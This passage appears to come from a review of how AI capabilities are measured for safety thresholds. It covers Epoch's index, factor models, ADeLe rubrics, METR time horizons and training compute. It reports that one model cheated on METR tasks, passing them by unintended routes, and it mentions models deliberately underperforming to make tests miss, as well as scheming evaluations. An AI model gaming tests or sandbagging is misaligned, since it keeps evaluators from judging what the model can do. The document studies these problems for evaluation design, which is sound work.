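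These changes are small. By Epoch's estimates, the frontier has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so 0.4 points is about ten days of progress. The 90% interval for o1, from 140.9 to 143.7, is seven times as wide as that 0.4-point change. The gap between the two systems is 19.0 points in both editions. Still, a rule that applied to every system above 161.5 would cover GPT-5.5 Pro under one edition and exempt it under the other. A regulator could avoid this by naming the edition in the rule, or by acting on the probability that a system is above the threshold.

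A more demanding check is whether conclusions hold under a different index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, tested several hypotheses using gaps in ECI values. When it used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index instead, two of the results kept the same direction. But the comparison was possible for only 55% of its 18,574 papers, and results can have the same direction under two indices while differing considerably in size.

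### Use in safety decisions

According to the third-party notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced an index of this kind in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its capability thresholds. The notes present the index as a way to track progress over time, which is different from marking a threshold. The companion notes *Epoch AI* add that Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and used about 300 systems, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch's, even though both organisations use the same method.

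A company that watches the index for sudden acceleration should expect false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress, and their method usually detected it within two or three months under moderate noise. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation.

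Governments and other developers seem to rely on different measures. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute measures cyberattack capability with time horizons, the length of task that a system can complete. OpenAI cited no value on any such index when it explained why it placed Astra at its Critical level.

A general index is also an odd choice for setting a threshold for cyberattacks, since the ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate Cyber ECI, for which Epoch added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* used a similar score, built from about fifteen benchmarks, to help assess Mythos Preview, and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a system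 can exploit a weakness, while an attacker also has to find one. Epoch also warns that it scales every domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the Cyber ECI can show a sudden jump by one system but not whether cyber ability is growing faster than general ability.

### Factor models and the role of size

The ECI assumes a single ability. Psychologists often allow for several, using a factor model:

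x = Lf + e

Here x is a list of one system's scores on different tests, and f is a shorter list of its abilities, or factors. L is a table of loadings, which are how much each ability contributes to each test, and e is the error specific to each test, such as error caused by an awkward answer format. With one factor, this is similar to the two-parameter model, but with a straight line instead of the S-shaped curve.

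The pattern of loadings is evidence about construct validity. If two tests measure skill at exploiting software, they should load on the same factor, and a history quiz should load on it much less. If every test loads on it equally, the evaluator has no grounds for calling it a cyber factor. Naming factors also requires care, because an analyst can replace two factors with mixtures of them and adjust the loadings without changing any prediction.

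Early factor analyses of language models found one large factor or something close to it. Burnell and colleagues (2023) fitted three factors to the results of 29 systems, but the fit fell short of the usual social science standards. The factor that explained the most variation correlated at 0.70 with system size, measured as the logarithm of parameter count. Ilić and Gignac (2024) used 591 systems and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. They called it "Artificial General Ability".

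Scaling laws predict a system's performance from its size or the computing power used to train it. The observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues (2024) instead use a few summary scores calculated from benchmark results. For 77 systems on seven benchmarks, one summary score captured about 80% of the variation. The method used results from weaker systems to predict how stronger ones would do on complex tasks, and did so more accurately than predictions from size or computing power alone.

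Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that these general abilities were largely proxies for model size. He used results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public record of tests on open systems ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. After he dropped systems with missing results, 4,395 remained, each with scores on 19 groups of multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, counting objects and following a series of swaps.

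He compared an ordinary factor model with five factors, Ruan and colleagues' method, and his own "structured capabilities model". In his model, a system's size influences its abilities and its abilities influence its scores, with room for error at each step. He tried the factor model and his own with both a straight line and an S-shaped curve.

Adding size improves the fit by some measures but not others. Kearns used two criteria, AIC and BIC, that score a statistical model on how likely it makes the observed data, with a penalty for each extra parameter. Among the versions with an S-shaped curve, adding size improved both by more than 3,200 points. But other indices, which measure how closely a model reproduces the correlations between tests, got slightly worse. CFI, where higher is better, fell from 0.984 to 0.978, and RMSEA, where lower is better, rose from 0.062 to 0.068. Both versions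 still fit acceptably by the usual standards. A natural reading is that size helps predict scores but affects some tasks in ways the five factors don't capture.

The linear factor model that left out size produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tests shared. Size accounted for about 47% of the differences between systems on this factor, more than on any other factor. In Kearns's own model, the dominant factor disappeared, and three factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size.

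His results support a weaker conclusion. The factor model with an S-shaped curve but no information about size also produced three main factors, explaining 41%, 37% and 14%. So the change of curve broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no further difference. Nor does size explain everything that the tests have in common. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and after Kearns removed the effect of size it was still 0.48. Something other than parameter count makes some systems better across the board, perhaps the amount and quality of their training data. (Whether a common factor is a real cause inside a system is a separate question.)

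Kearns then tested how well each method predicted results on tasks not used to estimate the abilities. He set aside one group of tasks at a time and estimated abilities from the other 18 groups. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing group to learn how they related to those abilities, then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method and 3.56 for size alone.

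His model's advantage over Ruan and colleagues' was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one group of tasks, on working out when something could have happened. The comparison with size alone better supports the idea of a general measure. Size gave the worst predictions for all 19 groups, so abilities estimated from tests contain information about unseen tasks that size does not.

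All of these tasks are multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, though, and none tests a dangerous capability. The sample of 4,395 systems may also be less varied than its size suggests. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 systems from the same leaderboard and cut them to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates, while Kearns kept every system with complete results.

### Ability and difficulty defined by each other

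In all these fits, a system counts as able because it succeeds at difficult tasks, and a task counts as difficult because systems fail it. This looks circular, and it is one reason Voudouris and colleagues deny that such fits measure capabilities at all.

The definitions are circular, but they aren't empty, because the scores can contradict them. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores with 253 adjustable numbers, so most of the scores could have failed to fit. A small case shows what the Rasch model rules out. For two systems A and B taking the same benchmark,

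ln(P_A / (1 − P_A)) − ln(P_B / (1 − P_B)) = θ_A − θ_B

The difficulty cancels out, so the gap between the systems should be the same on every benchmark. Suppose A scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, while B scores 88% and 50%. The gap in log-odds is 1 on both, as the model requires. If B scored 88% and 27% instead, the gap would be 1 on the easy benchmark and 0 on the hard one, and no choice of abilities and difficulties could reproduce all four scores. When the model holds, a comparison between two systems does not depend on which benchmark is used. In the two-parameter version, the gap is multiplied by the slope, so the evaluator must also know the slope.

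Real data fit the model only approximately, so the estimated difficulties depend on which systems took the tests. In the data from Ho and colleagues, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, while some Gemini models showed the reverse. If the sample had contained twice as many Claude models, SWE-bench Verified would have looked easier and GeoBench harder. A Gemini model could then have received a different ability estimate for the same scores. Factor models have a similar weakness. Part of the general factor in Kearns's data comes from including both very small and very large systems, and a sample of similarly sized frontier systems might show a smaller general factor. Kearns adds that the population of systems changes quickly, and that developers may release only those that did well in internal tests.

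A scale that analysts refit to whatever data they have depends on the other systems tested, even if the ECI's values have moved only slightly so far.

One remedy is to estimate the difficulties and slopes of a fixed set of anchor tasks once, then keep those values. Each new system's estimated ability then depends only on its own scores. Epoch already does something close to this for its domain indices, where it keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates only the abilities. A government institute could do the same with a private set of cyberattack tasks.

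Frozen anchors still depend on the systems that took them first. If anchor tasks leak into training data, systems will score higher on them without having become more able, and every new value will be too high. If the anchors become too easy, the institute needs new ones, which it must link to the old ones through systems that have taken both, and each link adds error. The anchors must also be equally hard for different kinds of systems of the same ability, a condition called measurement invariance. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argued that leaving out systems from before 2023 gave readers little evidence of how well the index would work once today's benchmarks become too easy. Epoch's rough plan was to keep the values of its two reference systems as it added benchmarks, though it now says in its FAQ that it may revisit them.

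A more ambitious remedy is to explain difficulty instead of only estimating it. In an explanatory item response model, the analyst predicts b from features of the task that anyone can check without running a system. Suppose that difficulty depends only on the number of steps in a task:

b = 0.4 × steps − 2

A five-step task then has a difficulty of 0 and a ten-step task a difficulty of 2. A system with θ = 1 should complete about half of tasks with seven or eight steps, so its ability score now has a meaning outside the scale. The formula also predicts results on tasks that nobody has tried. A twelve-step task should have a difficulty of 2.8, and this system should complete about 14% of such tasks. If it completes 60%, the formula is wrong or the system has an ability that the formula leaves out.

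This largely answers the charge of circularity, because the difficulty of a new task no longer depends on which systems failed it. Rubrics for rating a task's demands in advance are one source of such features. The number 0.4 still comes from the results of particular systems and might be different for systems built in another way, so the evaluators would have to check the formula on new tasks and new kinds of systems. In the ECI, Epoch infers difficulties entirely from the results, and nobody yet knows which features belong in the formula for cyberattacks.

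## Scales fixed before a system is tested

The oldest attempts to explain the difficulty of a task by its features took those features from mathematics. In the late 1990s José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, devised the C-test, in which people continue a series of letters. One item is a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, and the answer is g, because two series alternate. He calculated the difficulty of each series x from the programs that could generate it, using a formula from the computer scientist Leonid Levin:

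Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs p that print x, of length(p) + log₂ time(p)

A series is difficult if every program that prints it is long or slow. The first item has a difficulty of 9 and the second has a difficulty of 12. These numbers are fixed before anyone takes the test and don't depend on the results.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used a related idea to define the intelligence of any system π:

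Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ, meaning any set-up that gives the system observations and rewards. V is the total reward the system can expect there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. Nobody can use the formula directly, because no program can compute K in general, and K also depends on the programming language. Υ has a worse flaw as a measure of cyberattack capability: skill at breaking into a company's network would have almost no effect on it, because such a network takes an enormous number of bits to describe.

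### Rating tasks by what they demand

Hernández-Orallo is also a corresponding author of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the aim of the C-test but replaces program length with written rubrics. Its collection of rated questions, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), contains 16,108 text questions from 63 tasks in 20 published benchmarks. Each question has a rating on each of 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two, which the paper calls extraneous, cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.

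Every scale starts at 0, for a question that makes no demand of that kind, and rises through levels 1 to 4 to a top level of 5+. The rubric describes each level and gives three examples. A well-known puzzle about false beliefs shows how one question's ratings can differ between scales. Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the question may be level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

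ADeLe has no scale for security work. On a hypothetical one, running a published exploit unchanged could be level 1, and adapting it to a slightly different program level 2. Finding a familiar type of flaw in unfamiliar code could be level 3, combining several such flaws level 4, and discovering a new type of flaw in well-defended software level 5. An official could then set a threshold at one of these levels.

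Rating every question on every scale takes 289,944 judgements, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o make them. As a check, five people rated a sample of questions and then worked towards a consensus. Before the consensus, their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Agreement between GPT-4o and the consensus averaged 0.86 across the scales. Zhou and colleagues note that the levels have no ground truth and that human raters are not a gold standard, so the ratings also have to be tested by how well they predict results.

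To measure an ability, the evaluator runs one model on the rated questions. For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues kept only the 3,785 questions on which no other demand was rated higher than natural science. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. The curve crossed 50% at a demand of 4.3, which is the model's ability score. The model should answer more than half of level 3 questions correctly, and well over half of level 2 questions.

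This is again the item response formula, but the difficulty comes from a rubric instead of other models' failures, so one model's results are enough to estimate its ability. The estimate also avoids the defect that Voudouris and colleagues illustrated with their cup of tea, which is that an average score depends on how many of the questions are hard. Llama got 62% of the science questions right. If somebody copied the 699 hardest questions 500 times, its average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each difficulty level would stay the same, and so would its estimated ability of 4.3.

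Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check what benchmarks test. Many had too few easy or hard questions on the ability they were supposed to measure, or also required quite different abilities. Across the 15 language models they tested, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, did better at logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, at modelling other minds.

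### How well the ratings predict

A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is too low. To make more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each model. It takes the question's 18 demand ratings and a figure for how hard the answer is to guess, and returns the probability that the model will succeed.

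They compared predictions from the demand ratings with predictions from three alternatives: a numerical encoding of the question's text, a language model with extra training for the job, and the tested model's average accuracy. On questions like those in the training data, the demand ratings separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternative, and their probabilities were considerably more accurate. On tasks and benchmarks missing from the training data, the ratings predicted substantially better than the best alternative. This is the most important result for an evaluation-independent measure, because officials usually need predictions about tasks that nobody has tested.

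However, the successful predictor uses the 18 demands of each question, not the 18 abilities of the model. Its success is therefore good evidence that the rubrics identify what makes questions hard, but weaker evidence that a single number such as 4.3 summarizes what a model can do. The unfamiliar benchmarks also consisted of text questions, which are very different from an intrusion that takes hours.

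Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the work in *Nature* under the same title, keeping the 18 rubrics and the central claims. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* quotes the *Nature* paper's conclusion that the method addresses "saturation and overfitting to specific populations of benchmarks and AI systems respectively".

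The claim about other systems holds up well, since Llama's score of 4.3 does not depend on any other model's results. It does depend on GPT-4o's ratings of the questions, however. If GPT-4o's successor rated science questions half a level lower, every system's science score would drop by half a level. Evaluators could handle this by keeping old ratings fixed and having each new rater repeat a sample of them. They will have more trouble with questions the rater cannot solve, because it may misjudge what those questions require, and those questions matter for the strongest systems.

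A model's measured ability doesn't depend on how many questions there are at each level, but it can depend on what else those questions require. Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of level 4 science questions that require little else, and 40% of those that also require level 4 logic. On a battery with equal numbers of each, its success rate is 55% and its measured ability is slightly above 4. On a battery with only the second kind, its success rate is 40% and its measured ability is below 4. The result changes even though the scale is supposed to be absolute and the rubrics are the same.

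Zhou and colleagues also say that their scales do not saturate. The scales are open at the top in principle, but *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which uses ADeLe, describes 5+ as any demand beyond the rubric's highest example. Distinguishing two systems that both do well at that level will take new descriptions, examples and questions. Somebody also has to choose the scales. Scales chosen by judgment can still be useful, and sailors graded the wind from calm to hurricane by its effects on the sea long before they had instruments. But if an evaluator leaves out an ability, such as keeping track of a plan over several days, no profile will show it.

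### Human working time as the unit

One of ADeLe's extraneous scales, volume, rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs for a task. Zhou and colleagues keep it separate from ability because getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, though it takes no more skill at arithmetic. METR did almost the opposite and made human working time the whole scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

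METR treats task length as important in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the single steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can never recover from a mistake would complete a 69-step task only half the time.

The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software, each with written instructions and an automatic scorer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that several software engineers try each task, typically making about four attempts between them, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's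 estimate instead.

METR then runs a model on the tasks, ignores how long the model takes, and fits this curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The slope β is how fast success falls each time t doubles. When p is 50%, the left side is 0, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

If a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6, the left side must be ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, for 80% success. The task must therefore be 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter, a factor of about 5, which reduces 4 hours to about 48 minutes. A slope of this size is realistic. METR's first figures for GPT-5, reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.56.

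The choice of success rate greatly affects a threshold. By the same formula, the model with a 4-hour horizon has a 99% horizon of just over a minute and a 10% horizon of about 51 hours. A company looking for a dependable assistant might care about the 99% horizon, and an attacker who can keep trying might care about the 10% horizon. Both figures are far out on the curve, so they depend heavily on its assumed shape.

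### Does human time measure difficulty?

On the curve, every doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 26 AI systems by letting the relation between time and difficulty bend. The relation was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for these systems than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

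This improvement makes the scale less independent of the systems being tested. METR's original method fits each model separately, so one model's horizon does not depend on the others. Nguyen and Fithian fit a single bend to all 26 systems, and adding a new generation of systems could change it. The unit still comes from human work, but AI systems' results now determine how it converts into difficulty.

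The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed them and found that if they were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Leaving out failed attempts also biases the times downward. If two engineers finish a task in an hour and three others give up after a day, one hour understates how long the task takes. Accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28–47%.

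The rate of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the times by the same number doesn't change the doubling time. This helps forecasters, but such an error can still affect whether a system reaches a regulator's fixed threshold of 8 hours. ErnestScribbler mentions that METR may have had stronger engineers for the harder tasks, which could bias the trend too.

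### The same models on different suites

In January 2026 METR replaced its first task suite, TH1, with TH1.1. Its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the method as unchanged and the suite as larger. METR added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones and moved to new testing software. Many of the models hadn't changed, so the switch tests how much a model's time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it.

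The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR (2026) reported larger changes for other models, with a rise of 55% for GPT-5 and falls of 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. At that pace, GPT-5's rise equals nearly three months of progress and Opus 4.5's about three weeks.

The new suite did not change every horizon by the same proportion, so analysts cannot correct for it with a single number. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times as long on the new one. These shifts are well within METR's wide error margins, but a measure with a human unit is still sensitive to which human tasks go into it.

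Two months later METR corrected its statistical modelling, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. A 20% drop would take Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256, below its estimate on the old suite. A rule covering every model with a horizon above five hours would not have applied to Opus 4.5 in December, would have applied in January, and might not have applied in March.

These problems are minor compared with those METR had when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated on some tasks by passing them in ways their designers had not intended. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts. METR did not regard any of these figures as robust.

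Harding and Sharadin's account of capability suggests discarding the runs in which the model cheated, since it wasn't trying to do the task. But a model may cheat mostly on tasks that it can't do honestly, in which case discarding those runs would remove many likely failures and make the horizon too long. Counting them all as failures could make it too short, because the model might have managed some of those tasks if it had been unable to cheat. Closing the loophole and rerunning the tasks would give a cleaner answer. For cyberattacks, the distinction between cheating and doing the task is less clear even in principle, because hacking itself involves getting a result by a route that nobody intended.

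### Running out of long tasks

Measuring a horizon also requires tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" in the spring of 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Two of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are far above 16 hours. Human time has no upper limit as a unit, but each extension of the scale requires METR to pay several people to spend days or weeks on new tasks.

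*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* reports a similar problem with much shorter tasks. It estimates how long a task Astra can manage without writing out any reasoning first. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, too high for the usual curve to fit well. The analysts added ten made-up benchmarks with longer times to get a rough estimate, so their result is based partly on invented data.

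In its September report on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks instead of a large suite. The tasks included a contest to train a small language model quickly and judging a set of conceptual arguments. METR said the work was not meant to check compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

In November METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, whose full title also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and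 its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A person might design a clever evaluation in an afternoon and spend a week on a routine programming task, so ranking these tasks by length alone would get their order of difficulty wrong for current models.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

A time horizon is specific to a type of task. In 2025 METR applied its method to other benchmarks and found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks.

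OpenAI has reported similar differences within AI research. Its November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents succeeded in October at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's curve to the middle of those two bands gives a 50% horizon of a little over 2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. But agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. An average over such different jobs depends on how much of each kind of work OpenAI's researchers delegated.

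In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures of this kind to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

Some of that gap comes from differences in who is timed. METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the task, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A job that counts as 160 minutes on METR's scale could then count as 16 minutes inside OpenAI. This would still leave a factor of three or four, which the messiness of real work could well explain. His benchmark figures are also projections from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured horizons. Even so, a scale based on how long tasks take a human clearly needs to specify how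 familiar that person is with the task.

The UK's AI Security Institute keeps a separate time horizon for cyberattacks, which makes sense given these differences. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, when the institute published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, new models had exceeded that trend. For comparison, the institute put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months.

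Of the measures with an outside unit, this one comes closest to a dangerous capability that governments worry about. An official can understand "attacks that take an expert a full day" without knowing any benchmark. But the unit suits some parts of an attack better than others. Moving through a network one machine at a time is a long series of steps, much like the tasks METR had in mind. Finding an unknown flaw is more of a search, in which one expert may succeed in an hour and an equally good one may find nothing in a month. Since nobody can time humans on a flaw that no human has found, the institute can only build such a task from known flaws, which brings back the risk that the model has read about them.

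### Training compute

Rubrics and human times both require tests. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, requires none. For most language models it follows approximately from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This figure doesn't depend on any prompt or harness, no other model can change it, and a system can't lower it by deliberately failing a test. A developer also knows it before training begins. These properties are attractive to legislators, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

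Compute is the measure most independent of tests, but it measures what went into a model, and the relation between that and what the model can do keeps changing. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. GPT-5 was nevertheless more capable. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found it could gain more by putting additional effort into the later stages of training, where a model learns to reason through problems, than by making the first stage larger. A compute threshold could therefore have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to the more capable GPT-5.

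More recent evidence comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's own version of Epoch's index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But if METR is right, a regulator who watched only compute would have missed the acceleration.

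Training compute also doesn't show which abilities a model has. Two companies could each use 10²⁵ operations to train a model, one on source code and the other on novels, and the two models could differ greatly in their skill at finding software flaws. The measure also leaves out any improvement that comes from better tools and prompts after training.

The cutoff can still help an official decide which models to test first, since a frontier developer's largest training runs are an obvious place to look. It would need to be revised regularly as training methods improve, and the only way to tell where it should be is to test some models on both sides.

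## Whether danger can be a single number

The scales described so far measure what a system can do, or what went into building it. Officials use capability thresholds to mark danger, so they need to know whether a higher value always means a more dangerous system. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) assume that danger has its own scale, a single line from harmless to extremely dangerous. They place each system at a point y on that line and work out how likely a set of tests is to find that point.

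### Danger on a line

One way to treat danger as a single number is to assume that evaluators can order their tests by the severity of the danger each can detect, and that the tests cover some parts of this scale better than others. Evaluators then report ŷ, the highest level that any test detects. The system's true level is y_t, which depends on time t because newer systems tend to be more dangerous. Another assumption is that no test gives a false alarm, so ŷ is never above y_t.

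The probability that the estimate comes out at ŷ or lower is then

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du)

with the integral running from ŷ up to y_t. Here r(u) is the detection rate at level u, which is high where evaluators have many good tests and low where they have few or poor ones. Over a short stretch of the line, the chance of a detection is roughly r times the length of the stretch, so a rate of 0.5 gives about a 5% chance over a tenth of a level. The formula multiplies together the chances of a miss in every short stretch between ŷ and the true level.

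Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. If the detection rate is 0.5 along the whole scale, the chance that evaluators have still not noticed the crossing when the true level reaches 10 is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. If the evaluators have no money for the hardest tests, so that the rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of a miss rises to exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41%. If the developer had set its threshold in the region with few tests, the chance of a miss could exceed 80%.

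The estimates also come out too low. By the same formula, evaluators would on average estimate a level 10 system at about 8.0 with the first set of tests and about 5.4 with the second. Bova and colleagues define bias as the average estimate minus the true level, and write that it will be positive. By that definition it is negative, because the estimate can't exceed the true level, and elsewhere they describe their estimates as biased downward. The sign matters because readers might take a positive bias for a margin of safety.

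The model is most useful for deciding where to spend a testing budget. Evaluators who test only for dangers just beyond today's systems fall further behind as systems improve, while those who test only around a distant threshold get no warning that systems are approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between the two.

The 41% chance of a miss depends only on the order of the levels. Doubling the length of the line between levels 6 and 7 would halve the detection rate there but leave the chance of a miss unchanged. It would change the average estimates of 8.0 and 5.4, because they treat every one-level step as the same amount of danger.

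The multiplication also assumes that misses on different tests are independent. A badly built harness, or a model that underperforms on purpose, could make every test miss at once. If that happened one time in five, the chance of a miss would rise from 8% to 27%.

Bova and colleagues did not use real data. They considered Apollo Research's tests for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims by deception, and METR's tests of software work, but could not work out detection rates from either. Evaluators report pass rates for groups of tasks, real tests do give false alarms, and tracking one danger usually takes several suites. Bova and colleagues concede that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They also leave open how to combine estimates of several capabilities, although they think the greatest risks come from systems that have several at once.

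### Systems with no clear order

If one system is at least as capable as another in every respect, it seems fair to call it at least as dangerous. But this rule doesn't rank two systems when one is better at finding software flaws and the other is better at moving through a network unnoticed. Mathematicians call an ordering that can leave some pairs unranked a partial order.

Factor models suggest that most abilities rise together, which would make such pairs rare, but this pattern is weaker across individual tasks than across whole benchmarks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a study of tests for AI agents, looked for the single weighted sum of scores that best captures the differences between systems. This sum accounted for 67.1% of the variation across whole benchmarks but only 32.0% across individual tasks. Some of the drop is probably noise, because a result on one task is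 less reliable than an average over many. Still, a serious attack may depend on a handful of particular tasks, and the general trend is a poor guide to how a system will perform on them.

Averages are especially misleading when every step must succeed for harm to occur. For example, an attack might require finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it, and moving through the network to the target. System A succeeds at these steps 90%, 90% and 10% of the time, and system B succeeds at each 60% of the time. A has the higher average, 63% against 60%. But if the steps are independent, A completes the attack about 8% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), and B about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

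These are still single numbers, so the example shows a problem with averaging, not with using a single number. But the right way to combine the stages depends on the attack. If any one of the three were enough to get into a network, A would get in 99% of the time and B 94%, so A would again be the more dangerous system.

An evaluator who doesn't know how the abilities combine might rank the systems on each task and merge the rankings. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat this as an election in which the tasks are voters and the systems are candidates. They then apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. With three or more systems, no rule that uses only the rankings can meet three reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings: it places one system above another if every task does so,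 no single task always determines the outcome, and the order of two systems depends only on how the tasks order those two.

In practice, the condition that usually fails is that a comparison of two systems shouldn't depend on which other systems are included. In the paper's example, nine tasks rank systems A, B and C, and the evaluator counts how often each beats another. A and B have 10 wins each and C has 7. The evaluator then adds a fourth system, D, which loses to B on all nine tasks but beats A on three. B now has 19 wins and A has 16, though the order of A, B and C is the same as before on every task. A regulator using this rule would have called A and B equally dangerous before D was added and B more dangerous afterward, though neither system had changed. A measure that is independent of the evaluation can't change because another system was tested.

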